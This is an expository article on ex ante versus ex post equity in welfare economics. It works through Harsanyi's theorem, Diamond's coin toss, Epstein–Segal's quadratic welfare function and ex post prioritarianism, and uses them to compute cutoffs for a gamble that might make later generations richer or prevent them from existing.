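# Ex ante and ex post equity when a risk could end all later generations

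## The choice and the concepts needed to judge it

Ex ante and ex post equity are two ways to account for equality when evaluating risky policies. Both belong to welfare economics, which ranks policies by how well off they leave people. Ex ante ("before the event") equity is equality between people's prospects before anyone knows how the risk will turn out, while ex post ("after the event") equity is equality between the lives they end up with. Fleurbaey (2018), in *Welfare economics, risk and uncertainty*, weighs both approaches against utilitarianism, which ranks policies by the sum of everyone's utility, however unequally people share it.

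The disagreement between ex ante and ex post criteria has unusually high stakes when a policy might make every later generation richer but might also prevent all of them from existing. Each later generation can have good odds in advance even though none of them lives in one possible future. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber have developed several criteria for judging such cases. Whether ex ante and ex post criteria lead to sharply different choices here depends on their formulas, and a worked example is the easiest way to check.

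### A gamble over nine later generations

Suppose there are ten generations of one person each, starting with the present one. Society can take a safe path that gives every generation a utility of 4, or it can gamble. The gamble also leaves the present generation at 4. With probability 1 − q, it gives each of the nine later generations a utility of 9, and with probability q, none of the nine exists.

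| | Present generation | Each of the nine later generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Gamble, survival (probability 1 − q) | 4 | 9 | 85 |
| Gamble, extinction (probability q) | 4 | no existence, scored 0 | 4 |

In this example, each criterion's cutoff is the highest extinction probability q at which someone who follows the criterion would still take the gamble. A higher cutoff means a higher tolerance for extinction risk.

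The 0 for non-existence is a placeholder. It treats never existing as a life with a utility of 0, so that the gamble fits the standard theory, which assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. That treatment is open to question, and the question becomes important when an evaluator has to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

### States, prospects and expected utility

A *state* is one way the uncertainty could resolve. The gamble has two states, survival and extinction. A *prospect* lists what each person gets in each state, along with the probabilities of the states. The gamble and the safe path are both prospects, though the safe path gives the same result in both states. A person's *expected utility* is the average of their utilities across the states, weighted by probability. For each later generation under the gamble, it is 9(1 − q) + 0 × q, or 9(1 − q). If q is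 one third, this equals 6.

Economists usually obtain utility numbers from attitudes to risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the method using fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and these have utilities 1 and 0. If the person finds a strawberry for certain exactly as good as a probability *p* of a banana and otherwise a coconut, the strawberry's utility is *p*. On the gamble's scale, a utility of 4 means that a life at 4 is exactly as good for someone as a 4/9 chance of a life at 9 and a 5/9 chance of 0. The method works for anyone whose evaluations satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. Roughly, the person can compare any two prospects, ranks them without cycles, does not reverse a ranking when the same third possibility is mixed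 equally into both, and thinks that a small enough probability of any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, also assumes that utilities are comparable between people, that expected utility correctly measures each person's interests before the risk resolves, and that a single evaluator supplies the probabilities. These assumptions suit the gamble too. Without the last one, people can agree for incompatible reasons. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe a prospect in which A gets 20 in the first state and −10 in the second, while B gets the reverse. A gives the first state a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.4, so each expects 8 and prefers the prospect to a sure 0, but only because each thinks their own winning state is more likely. This problem does not arise in the gamble,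 because q is the same for everyone.

The utilitarian cutoff follows directly. The expected total under the gamble is 85(1 − q) + 4q, and a utilitarian accepts if this is at least 40. The present generation gets 4 either way and drops out of the comparison, which leaves

9(1 − q) ≥ 4, so q ≤ 5/9, or about 0.556.

A utilitarian would therefore take the gamble even if extinction were somewhat more likely than survival. A 4/9 chance of 9 is by construction worth the same to a person as a sure 4, so this result is close to a restatement of what the numbers mean, though it may look reckless. The threshold stays at 5/9 even if the evaluator gives more distant generations less weight, because every later generation faces the same comparison between 4 and 9(1 − q).

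### Inequality aversion and two principles

Someone who cares about equality can replace the sum of utilities with a sum of transformed utilities. The transformation, written φ (phi), is increasing, so a gain to anyone still counts as an improvement, and concave, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. If φ is the square root, raising a person's utility from 4 to 5 adds about 0.24 to the social total, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds about 0.16.

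If two people have utilities of 1 and 9, the square roots sum to 4, just as they do if both people have a utility of 4. An evaluator who uses this φ is therefore indifferent between the two distributions, although the equal one has 2 fewer units of total utility. The utility level of 4 is the "equally distributed equivalent" of the unequal pair. The square root keeps the arithmetic simple, but Mongin and Pivato note that applied economists use many other concave functions.

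In the running gamble, φ matters in both states because utility is unequal in each. Only the safe path gives everyone equal utility. In the survival state, the present generation has less than half the utility of its successors. In the extinction state, under the provisional scoring, one person has 4 and nine have 0.

Two principles constrain how φ can enter the evaluation. The first, *ex ante Pareto*, is that a prospect is better if it gives everyone a higher expected utility. If a coin toss gives two people 10 each on heads and 0 each on tails, both have an expected utility of 5, so the toss is better than a sure 4 for each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger form, which also covers cases where at least one person gains and the others are unaffected. If q is 0.5, each later generation in the running gamble has an expected utility of 4.5 instead of 4 and the present generation loses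 nothing, so by this form the gamble is better than the safe path. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the principle as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that what is good overall depends only on what is good for each person.

*Statewise dominance* is the principle that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better in every state. Suppose one policy gives two people 5 each on heads and 7 each on tails, and another gives them 4 each on heads and 6 each on tails. The first has the better outcome however the coin lands, so it is the better policy. An outcome counts as better by whatever standards the evaluator uses. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2020) points out that dominance only requires judgments of prospects to be consistent with judgments of final results.

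Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the evaluator's values and knows which state is the true one. If one prospect has the better outcome in every state, the evaluator already knows that the adviser would recommend it, and so has no reason to choose another. Dominance rules out some ways of reaching a verdict on the gamble in the running example, but it cannot settle the choice, because the gamble turns out better than the safe path if it ends in survival and worse if it ends in extinction.

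Harsanyi's theorem, the central result in this area, assumes *social expected utility*, which means that the evaluator assigns a social value to each outcome and ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of those values. This condition is stronger than dominance, so anyone who meets it also respects dominance.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that social expected utility and ex ante Pareto together leave very little room for a concern with equality. In Mongin and Pivato's formulation, the theorem has three premises:

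- Each individual's preferences over prospects satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The social evaluator's preferences over prospects satisfy them too.
- Social preferences obey the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the evaluator, and if some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the evaluator prefers it.

It follows that there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every prospect p,

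W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where W is the social expected utility and U₁ to Uₙ are the individual ones.

The reason can be seen with just two people, in an argument adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. Write W(x, y) for the social value of an outcome in which the first person has x and the second has y, and set W(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, both people get 9 on heads and both get 0 on tails. In the other, the first person gets 9 on heads and the second gets 9 on tails, with 0 for whoever loses. Each person has an expected utility of 4.5 in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. Social expected utility then gives

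½W(9, 9) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(9, 0) + ½W(0, 9),

and therefore W(9, 9) = W(9, 0) + W(0, 9). The same reasoning works for any other pair of utilities, so the social value of an outcome splits into one part for each person.

The last step is to show that each part is proportional to that person's utility. If the second person's utility is fixed at 0, a certain utility of 4 for the first person is exactly as good for them as a 4/9 chance of 9 and otherwise 0, and the second person is unaffected. By the Pareto principle, the evaluator must also be indifferent, so W(4, 0) is 4/9 of W(9, 0). Only a straight line through zero meets this condition at every utility level, so φ cannot be strictly concave.

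The coin tosses differ only in whether the two people share a fate, and Harsanyi's premises make that irrelevant. The example also relies on outcomes in which one person has 9 and the other 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's proof assumed people's outcomes could be freely recombined in this way, though he stated this assumption explicitly only in 1992. They consider it harmless because ethical theory can consider any logically possible case. In the running gamble, however, either all the later generations live or none do. Other proofs don't need free recombination, but the weights they give people may not be unique. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives a condition that makes the weights unique up to a common scale. For each person, there must be two prospects that differ in value only for that person. Nine generations that always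 share one fate don't meet this condition, so choices among such prospects could not reveal each generation's weight.

The theorem does not require equal weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, need further axioms to determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. With equal weights, the evaluator is indifferent to how utility is distributed, so utilities of 5 and 5 are as good as 10 and 0.

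Amartya Sen objected that none of this establishes utilitarianism, because the utilities in the theorem come from attitudes to risk and need not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the point. If utility is the square root of well-being, the sum of utilities is higher when two people have 5 units of well-being each than when one has 10 and the other has none, even though total well-being is the same. So the theorem permits some priority for the worse off, but individuals' own aversion to risk determines how much. Sen's objection does not support an evaluator who thinks inequality is bad beyond that and wants to apply φ to the utilities themselves. The 4s and 9s in the gamble are utilities in this sense, so they already reflect attitudes to risk.

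### What an egalitarian has to give up

Mongin and Pivato illustrate the conflict with a small example. Two people, A and B, face a fair coin toss and can choose between two prospects.

| | Heads (A, B) | Tails (A, B) | Expected utility of each | Sum of square roots, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect M | 9, 81 | 81, 9 | 45 | 12 |
| Prospect N | 25, 64 | 64, 25 | 44.5 | 13 |

An evaluator who uses the square root as φ thinks N has the better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails, so N is better by statewise dominance. But A and B both have higher expected utility under M, so M is better by ex ante Pareto. No one can consistently use this φ to rank outcomes and accept both principles.

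The example needs only dominance, so the egalitarian gains nothing by adopting one of the many alternatives to expected utility theory that keep it. Relaxing the Pareto principle slightly does not achieve much either. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if an evaluator keeps social expected utility and goes against unanimous judgments by at most ε on the social utility scale, the evaluator's social utility is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities. A strongly egalitarian evaluator who keeps social expected utility must therefore be willing to override unanimity by a wide margin.

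A proposal by John Broome and Peter Hammond would avoid the choice by keeping the utilitarian sum and including the badness of inequality in each person's utility. Fleurbaey finds this elegant but incomplete, because it leaves open how inequality should affect those utilities, and some simple ways of including it amount to ex post egalitarianism.

Otherwise, Fleurbaey and Zuber describe two responses in the literature. The ex ante position, taken by Peter Diamond in 1967 and later by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, gives up social expected utility to account for fairness in people's chances. It keeps ex ante Pareto and, in the example, leads to choosing M, even if the evaluator thinks N turns out better whichever way the coin lands. The ex post position, taken by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico and by Fleurbaey himself, limits the Pareto principle instead. Its supporters still respect unanimity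 about final outcomes, but not always about risky prospects. This position leads to choosing N, which both A and B would have turned down.

In the running gamble, ex ante and ex post evaluators disagree about where to apply φ. An ex ante evaluator applies it to each later generation's expected utility, 9(1 − q). An ex post evaluator applies it to the utilities in the survival state and the extinction state separately, then averages the results across the two states.

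## Equity between expected utilities

An ex ante evaluator averages each person's utility across the states, applies φ to each average, and adds up the results. For a prospect p that affects n people, this gives

V(p) = φ(U₁(p)) + … + φ(Uₙ(p)),

where U₁ to Uₙ are the expected utilities. Mongin and Pivato let φ differ from person to person, but a single φ treats everyone alike. Because φ is increasing, the formula respects ex ante Pareto. Because φ is concave, an evaluator who uses it will give up some total expected utility to spread the rest more evenly.

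The most egalitarian version is *maximin*, which picks the prospect that makes the lowest expected utility as high as possible. *Leximin* refines this by breaking ties on the second-lowest expected utility, then the third-lowest, and so on. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on where to locate a shared facility, applies maximin to costs. The ex ante aim is to minimise the largest expected cost to any person, and the ex post aim is to minimise the expected value of the largest cost. If a fair coin decides which of two people pays 10, the largest expected cost is 5, but the expected value of the largest cost is 10 because one of them always pays 10.

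### Diamond's coin

The best-known argument for caring about expected utilities is a two-person example that Peter Diamond published in 1967. Ann and Bob have equal claims to a prize that they cannot share, and it would give either of them a utility of 4. Society can give the prize to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected utilities | Sum of their square roots |
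|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize to Ann | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2 |
| Coin toss | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | 2.83 |

A utilitarian is indifferent, because the expected total is 4 either way. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake", and the ex ante formula also ranks the toss higher. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) quotes Diamond's phrase in discussing two patients who need the same kidney.

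Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, lists the Vietnam draft lottery, jury summonses and random tax audits as American policies that treat people equally in advance and unequally afterwards. He also notes that democracies usually want equal treatment afterwards. For example, Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax.

Harsanyi was not persuaded and replied in 1975 that people who act for society must follow "higher standards of rationality" than they do in private life, as *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts. For him, this meant keeping the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third possibility into two prospects never changes their ranking. Sen denied that a higher standard had to include this axiom. Mongin and Pivato side with Sen because Diamond's example is a test of whether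 the axioms of expected utility are rational for society.

### Epstein and Segal's version

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, turned Diamond's intuition into a theorem. They kept expected utility for individuals, the strong form of ex ante Pareto and a continuity condition. In place of independence, they used two other axioms for society:

- *Randomization preference:* if society is indifferent between two prospects, but someone prefers the first and someone else prefers the second, then a fair coin toss between them is better than either.
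- *Mixture symmetry:* if society is indifferent between two prospects, then a lottery with a 1/3 chance of the first and a 2/3 chance of the second is as good as a lottery with the odds reversed. The same goes for any other odds.

For Ann and Bob, the two axioms together make a fair coin better than any biased one. Epstein and Segal proved that all these conditions hold exactly when a quadratic function of people's expected utilities can represent the social ranking. The function must be increasing, and it must also be strictly quasi-concave, which means that averaging two different but equally good lists of expected utilities produces a better list. If utilities are positive, one version for two people is

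W = A(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂, with 0 ≤ A < 1.

If A were 1, W would be the square of the total, and the ranking would be utilitarian. With A at 0.5, giving Ann the prize scores 8 and tossing the coin scores 12.

The sum of square roots satisfies randomization preference but not mixture symmetry. Prospects with expected utilities of (1, 9) and (4, 4) both score 4. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of the first and a 3/4 chance of the second gives (3.25, 5.25) and scores 4.094, while swapping the chances gives (1.75, 7.75) and scores 4.107. The simpler formula justifies this small departure from mixture symmetry, and Epstein and Segal say that any strictly quasi-concave function can express a concern for fair chances.

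### The running gamble

Each later generation's expected utility in the running gamble is 9(1 − q), so an ex ante evaluator who uses the square root accepts if

√4 + 9√(9(1 − q)) ≥ 10√4.

The present generation's term cancels, leaving √(9(1 − q)) ≥ √4. Because the square root is increasing, this is equivalent to 9(1 − q) ≥ 4, so the cutoff is q = 5/9, the same as for a utilitarian.

Any other increasing φ gives the same answer, however concave it is. The choice of φ can change a verdict only when the evaluator has to weigh some people's gains in expected utility against others' losses. Here the nine later generations all gain or all lose in expectation, and nobody's expected utility moves in the opposite direction. Epstein and Segal's quadratic also gives 5/9, because it respects ex ante Pareto.

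Maximin gives the same cutoff. When q is below 5/9, the present generation has the lowest expected utility under both options, so maximin ranks the two options equally. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the gamble. Above 5/9, the later generations become the worst off in expectation, and both rules reject the gamble.

### When caution has a cost

The result changes if avoiding the risk makes the present generation worse off. Suppose there are only two generations. Caution gives the present generation 2.25 and the future one 6.25. The gamble gives the present generation 4. It gives the future generation 9 with probability 1 − q, and otherwise that generation never exists, which still counts as 0.

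A utilitarian compares caution's total utility of 8.5 with the gamble's expected total of 4 + 9(1 − q), and accepts the gamble up to q = 0.5. The ex ante evaluator adds the square roots of the generations' expected utilities, which gives √2.25 + √6.25 = 4 for caution and 2 + 3√(1 − q) for the gamble. The gamble is at least as good when √(1 − q) ≥ 2/3, so the cutoff is q = 5/9. Caring about equality makes this evaluator more willing than a utilitarian to risk extinction, because caution takes 1.75 from the poorer generation. At the cutoff, each generation has an expected utility of 4 under the gamble, which is the equally distributed equivalent of 2.25 and 6.25. Under maximin, the cutoff rises to 0.75, where the future generation's expected utility falls to 2.25.

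The effect reverses if the present generation is the richer one. In the second row below, caution takes 3.25 from a present generation that would otherwise have 12.25.

| Caution (present, future) | Gamble (present, future) | Cutoff, plain sum | Cutoff, square roots | Cutoff, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25, 6.25 | 4, 9 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.75 |
| 9, 4 | 12.25, 9 or 0 | 0.917 | 0.75 | 0.556 |

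Ex ante inequality aversion does not by itself favour caution or recklessness about extinction. Its effect depends on who pays for safety and how well off they are compared with what later generations can expect. For people who think their descendants will be much richer, it weakens the case for sacrifices now.

### Good odds, bad outcomes

The main objection to the ex ante approach is that it violates statewise dominance. Fleurbaey imagines that climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution is much worse than without climate change. But if nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante evaluator has to call the change harmless.

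For example, suppose that each of two regions would have 4 without climate change. With it, one region gets 9 and the other gets 0, with equal probability. Each region then expects 4.5. An ex ante evaluator who adds the square roots of the regions' expectations prefers the change, scoring it at 4.24 and the status quo at 4. But adding the square roots of the actual outcomes gives only 3, whichever region gets the 9. Mongin and Pivato use two prospects with the same structure, M and N, to set dominance against ex ante Pareto.

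Diamond's coin raises a similar problem. Suppose Ann could have 4.1 and Bob 0.1 for certain. An impartial evaluator must prefer this to either result of the toss, because the better-off person and the worse-off person would both have more. But its ex ante score is only 2.34, so the evaluator would still rather toss the coin.

A common defence, associated with John Broome, is that these descriptions leave something out. Losing after a fair lottery is different from losing without having had a chance, and if the utilities reflected this, preferring the coin would no longer violate dominance. Fleurbaey agrees that if fair chances matter, the figures 4 and 0 omit relevant information. Bradley and Stefánsson also see some truth in the defence, but point out that it does not settle how to redescribe the outcomes or whether a redescription can avoid contradictions.

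The defence is less convincing in the climate case. To make each scenario as good as the status quo, the evaluator would have to count the losing region's utility as 1 instead of 0, only because it might have won. That is at least arguable when a society holds a lottery to be fair to people with equal claims, but it is harder to believe when the outcome depends on a change in rainfall that nobody chose as a fair procedure.

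The gamble on extinction does not raise this problem. It arises in the climate example because winners and losers trade places between the two states, so everyone has reasonable odds but the result is certain to be bad. In the gamble, the later generations all gain or all lose together, so dominance does not favour either option. Dominance does not settle the two-generation cases either. Still, someone who uses the ex ante formula for extinction needs a reason not to use it elsewhere, and the formula would give the wrong answer for a policy that enriched one future century and ruined another, with a coin toss deciding which.

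### Tossing the coin again

Fleurbaey attributes a second objection to Roger Myerson, Broome and Peter Hammond. Suppose society tosses Diamond's coin and Ann wins. If the evaluator then reassesses the situation, giving Ann the prize means expected utilities of 4 and 0, while another toss would restore 2 and 2. So the evaluator tosses again, and by the same reasoning never hands over the prize.

*Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms* (Prettenthaler, 2008) gives an example with more realistic stakes. Two people, A and B, face a 5% chance of a disaster. The best plan by ex ante maximin gives them (500, 1,000) if there is no disaster and (1,000, 400) if there is one. A's expected utility is 525 and B's is 970, and no other plan gives the worse-off person as high an expected utility. But after a disaster, B is worse off, with 400, and society can still switch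 to (500, 500). An evaluator who applies maximin afresh at that point will switch. If everyone could foresee this, A's expected utility would have been only 500, so the switch removes the advantage the plan was meant to give A.

Utilitarians avoid such reversals. Myerson (1981) proved in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* that a rule for social choice must be utilitarian if it satisfies Pareto optimality and a linearity condition. Prettenthaler interprets linearity as requiring the same choice whether the options are evaluated before or after the uncertainty resolves. Myerson thought a difference in timing need not cause conflict, because everyone would agree that planning ahead is better. For example, two people would both prefer a fair toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to a certain (4, 4). Prettenthaler doubts that a true egalitarian would call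 the result of that toss equitable.

Epstein and Segal reply that the evaluator should judge each remaining option as part of the whole original lottery, including the branch in which Bob would have won. Bob has already had his chance, so he and Ann no longer have the equal claims they had before the toss. If Ann now gets the prize, the expected utilities from the original standpoint are 2 and 2, and their square roots sum to 2.83. If society instead tosses a second time when Ann wins the first, her overall chance of the prize falls to 1/4 and Bob's rises to 3/4. The expected utilities are then 1 and 3, and their square roots sum to only 2.73, so the evaluator prefers to stop after one toss.

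This reply requires rejecting what Hammond calls consequentialism, the view that only what can still happen matters to a choice. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, also argues that ignoring the past is a poor principle for collective decisions, though it is standard for individual ones. The reply works logically, and Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, accept that it can repair the inconsistency, but they consider the failure of dominance more serious.

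### When later evaluators belong to later generations

The reply needs a date from which to start counting chances, and Epstein and Segal's model leaves this date open. This matters for their answer to another of Harsanyi's objections, that birth is already a great lottery, so a bureaucratic one adds nothing. They answered that if nature has already given people a fair chance, their axioms may not require another lottery. Whether Bob has had his chance therefore depends on how far back the evaluator looks.

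When the evaluators at different dates belong to different generations, they can easily disagree about this. Suppose society takes the two-generation gamble with q at 0.5, and the future generation survives. It has 9 and the older generation has 4. The two overlap, and either can transfer utility to the other at a one-to-one rate. If the younger generation evaluates prospects only from now on, equality requires it to hand over 2.5, leaving both with 6.5. At the time of the original choice, however, the older generation expected 4 and the younger one 4.5, so a transfer of 0.5 in the event of survival is enough to equalise their prospects. An evaluator who counts past chances still requires only 0.5, because the younger generation ran a risk that the older one did not.

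Epstein and Segal defend keeping to the plan partly because a decision maker who abandoned it would lose credibility. This argument makes most sense when the same decision maker is in charge throughout. The younger generation in the example made no plan and couldn't have agreed to one. Its claim to keep the extra 2 also depends on treating its own possible non-existence as bad luck that it escaped, which raises the further question of whether someone who might never exist has an expected utility at all. The dispute can only arise among survivors, because if the gamble ends in extinction, no later generation is left to reconsider the plan.

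Later evaluators could ignore the distant past, but this is hard to combine with egalitarianism. *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights* (Hammond, 1988) derives classical utilitarianism from dynamically consistent, consequentialist norms, the "ethical irrelevance of distant ancestors", a form of ethical liberalism and a weak continuity condition. An evaluator who is averse to inequality therefore has to reject at least one of these.

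The ex ante formulas differ in how much an evaluator must know about the past. With a sum of φ terms, the terms for the dead cancel in any choice that cannot affect them, so the evaluator needs only the past chances of people who are still affected. Under Epstein and Segal's quadratic, the welfare of the dead can matter too. With A at 0 and one dead person whose utility was d, the ranking of prospects for two living people depends on U₁U₂ + d(U₁ + U₂). Expected utilities of (4, 4) then rank above (1, 9) if d is less than 3.5 and below (1, 9) if d is greater, so the choice between equality and a higher total for the living depends on how well their ancestor lived.

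## Equity between realised outcomes

The simplest ex post criterion is the expected value of the sum of φ terms. If uᵢ(s) is person i's utility in state s and π(s) is that state's probability, its formula is

W(p) = Σₛ π(s) × [φ(u₁(s)) + … + φ(uₙ(s))].

This criterion is known as ex post prioritarianism. Prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit made influential in a 1991 lecture, is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Wlodek Rabinowicz, Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico have defended the ex post version. Voorhoeve (2013) reviews Adler's book on the subject in *Matthew D. Adler* and describes the book's core idea as using this formula to design large-scale public policies.

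Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, prove that a ranking of prospects must take this form if it satisfies five conditions:

- *Social expected utility*, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- *Strong Pareto without risk:* a riskless prospect is better if someone gains and nobody loses.
- *Pigou–Dalton:* in riskless cases, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as they do not trade places.
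- *Continuity:* small changes in utilities never cause jumps in the ranking.
- *Independence of the unconcerned:* people who face the same prospect under both options make no difference to the choice between them.

Adler and colleagues defend the last condition by arguing that if archaeologists proved Cleopatra had a miserable life, this should not change today's public policy. Epstein and Segal's quadratic can violate this condition.

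### A lower cutoff

In the running gamble, the present generation adds √4 = 2 to the total whatever happens. Each later generation adds 2 on the safe path. Under the gamble it adds 3 if it survives and 0 if it does not, or 3(1 − q) on average. The ex post evaluator therefore accepts if

3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q ≤ 1/3.

The utilitarian and ex ante cutoffs are both 5/9, so those evaluators require only a 4/9 chance of survival, while the ex post evaluator requires a 2/3 chance. If q is 0.4, each later generation expects 5.4 instead of 4 and the present generation loses nothing, but the ex post evaluator still rejects the risk. This violates the strong form of ex ante Pareto.

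The evaluator refuses the gamble because applying a concave φ state by state adds to any risk aversion already in the utilities. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, points out that using φ this way both gives priority to the worse off within an outcome and makes the evaluator more averse to risk. Only the second effect matters in this gamble. Inequality does not explain the refusal, since the nine later generations are equal to one another in both states and the cutoff would be the same if there were only one of them. The cutoff would also be 1/3 if the present generation had 400 instead of 4, because its term cancels.

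A more concave φ makes the ex post evaluator more cautious but leaves the ex ante cutoff where it was.

| φ | Ex ante cutoff | Ex post cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Square root | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| Fourth root | 0.556 | 0.184 |
| Logarithm | 0.556 | 0 |

The ex post figures also depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set. Adding 16 to every utility in the example would not change anyone's attitude to risk, but it would raise the ex post cutoff with square roots from 0.333 to 0.528. The ex ante cutoff would stay at 0.556. Someone who uses the ex post sum with square roots therefore needs a meaningful zero for well-being, which attitudes to risk alone do not determine.

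### Deciding with full information

The main argument for judging equity ex post is that people's expected utilities reflect their ignorance of what will happen to them. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) opens with the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 advice against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force gave this advice because it judged that for each woman the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

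To isolate the issue, they imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. She has two medicines and can give either one to both children. Full sight has a utility of 1, a considerable impairment 0.8 and a severe one 0.65. There are two equally likely states of the world.

| | State 1 (Adam, Bill) | State 2 (Adam, Bill) | Expected utility of each |
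|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | 1, 0.65 | 0.65, 1 | 0.825 |

Teresa is an egalitarian. If she knew that the risky medicine would cure Adam and leave Bill with 0.65, she would choose the medicine with equal outcomes, and she would do the same if their roles were reversed. This requires more aversion to inequality than the square root provides. Ex ante Pareto nevertheless favours the risky medicine.

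Teresa might try to justify the risky medicine to each child by saying that a guardian concerned only with that child would have chosen it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that such a guardian would choose it only for lack of information. If Teresa knew that Bill would be the loser while his guardian still thought the odds were even, she could hardly cite the guardian's approval to Bill. An ideal guardian would know what was going to happen. Teresa can work out that two such guardians would disagree, and that she would side with the one whose child was about to lose, whichever child that was. She should therefore choose the equal medicine now.

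This conclusion rests on statewise dominance. The guardians add a reason to let it override ex ante Pareto: the unanimity would disappear if everyone knew the facts.

Fleurbaey makes the same point by comparing Diamond's coin toss, in which Ann or Bob gets 4 and the other gets 0, with a sure 2 for each. Both people expect 2 either way, so an ex ante evaluator is indifferent. If the ex post score is the sum of the square roots of what each person gets, the toss scores 2 and the sure 2 for each scores 2.83. Before the toss, the evaluator already knows that one person will end up with 4 and the other with 0. Who gets which is unknown, but that doesn't matter to an impartial evaluator, who therefore has full information for practical purposes.

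One might object that in a truly indeterministic world there is no fact about the coin to be ignorant of. Fleurbaey answers that most practical risks involve ignorance of existing facts, and that even in an indeterministic world, someone who knows the final state knows more about the outcome than someone who does not.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether an equal chance has value beyond ruling out favouritism. If it does, they would include it in the description of each outcome, as Broome does in defending Diamond's coin toss. Teresa would then ask whether two considerable impairments are better than one cure and one severe impairment after a fair lottery. She might choose the risky medicine, but that would still be the choice she would make with full information.

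### When nobody is certain to lose

The argument does not extend to the running gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that it implies nothing when only one person's interests are at stake, or when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. If Adam were the only patient, a fully informed Teresa would choose the risky medicine in state 1 and the equal one in state 2, so without knowing the state she could not infer which she would choose.

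The nine later generations are in Adam's position. Suppose each has a guardian who knows how the gamble will end, setting aside whether someone who never exists can have one. All nine guardians recommend the gamble if it ends in survival and the safe path if it ends in extinction. The evaluator cannot tell in advance which they will recommend. But no later generation gains at another's expense in either state, so the argument gives no reason to override the expected utility they have in common.

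The argument does support rejecting a different policy, one that is certain to give five of the later generations 9 and leave the other four with lives at 0, with a lottery deciding which four. Each generation's expected value is 5, so ex ante Pareto ranks this policy above a sure 4. But whichever four lose, the later generations' square roots sum to 15, compared with 18 on the safe path. An evaluator who uses this φ would reject the policy if they knew which four would lose, so they should also reject it before the lottery.

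If q is 4/9 in the shared gamble, each later generation again has a 5/9 chance of 9, and the expected sum of their square roots is again 15. The ex post sum is the same in both cases because it depends only on each person's own chances, not on whether people win and lose together. The full-information argument justifies rejecting the lottery, where four generations are certain to lose, but not rejecting the shared gamble.

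The present generation complicates this slightly, because it stays at 4 while the others go up or down. Fleurbaey considers similar cases, where one group shares a risk and everyone else is unaffected. He finds it hard to reject the group's own judgment, because nobody can know beforehand that the risk will harm anyone. But he also notes that the unaffected people's position is somewhat informative. In the running gamble, the worst-off person cannot end up above 4 and may end up at 0, which matters to an evaluator who gives extra weight to whoever is worst off. This could be a reason for caution, but it does not support the ex post sum's cutoff of 1/3, because that cutoff does not depend on how well off the present generation is.

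### Overriding people who agree and stay equal

Fleurbaey uses this gap to object to the sum of φ. Suppose two people can either get 4 each for certain or take a fair coin flip that gives them 9 each on heads and 0 each on tails. Both expect 4.5 from the coin and would choose it, and they will be equal however it lands. But the expected sum of square roots is 3 for the coin and 4 for the sure option, so the ex post evaluator overrules them. Fleurbaey asks how a concern about inequality could justify this kind of paternalism when there is no inequality.

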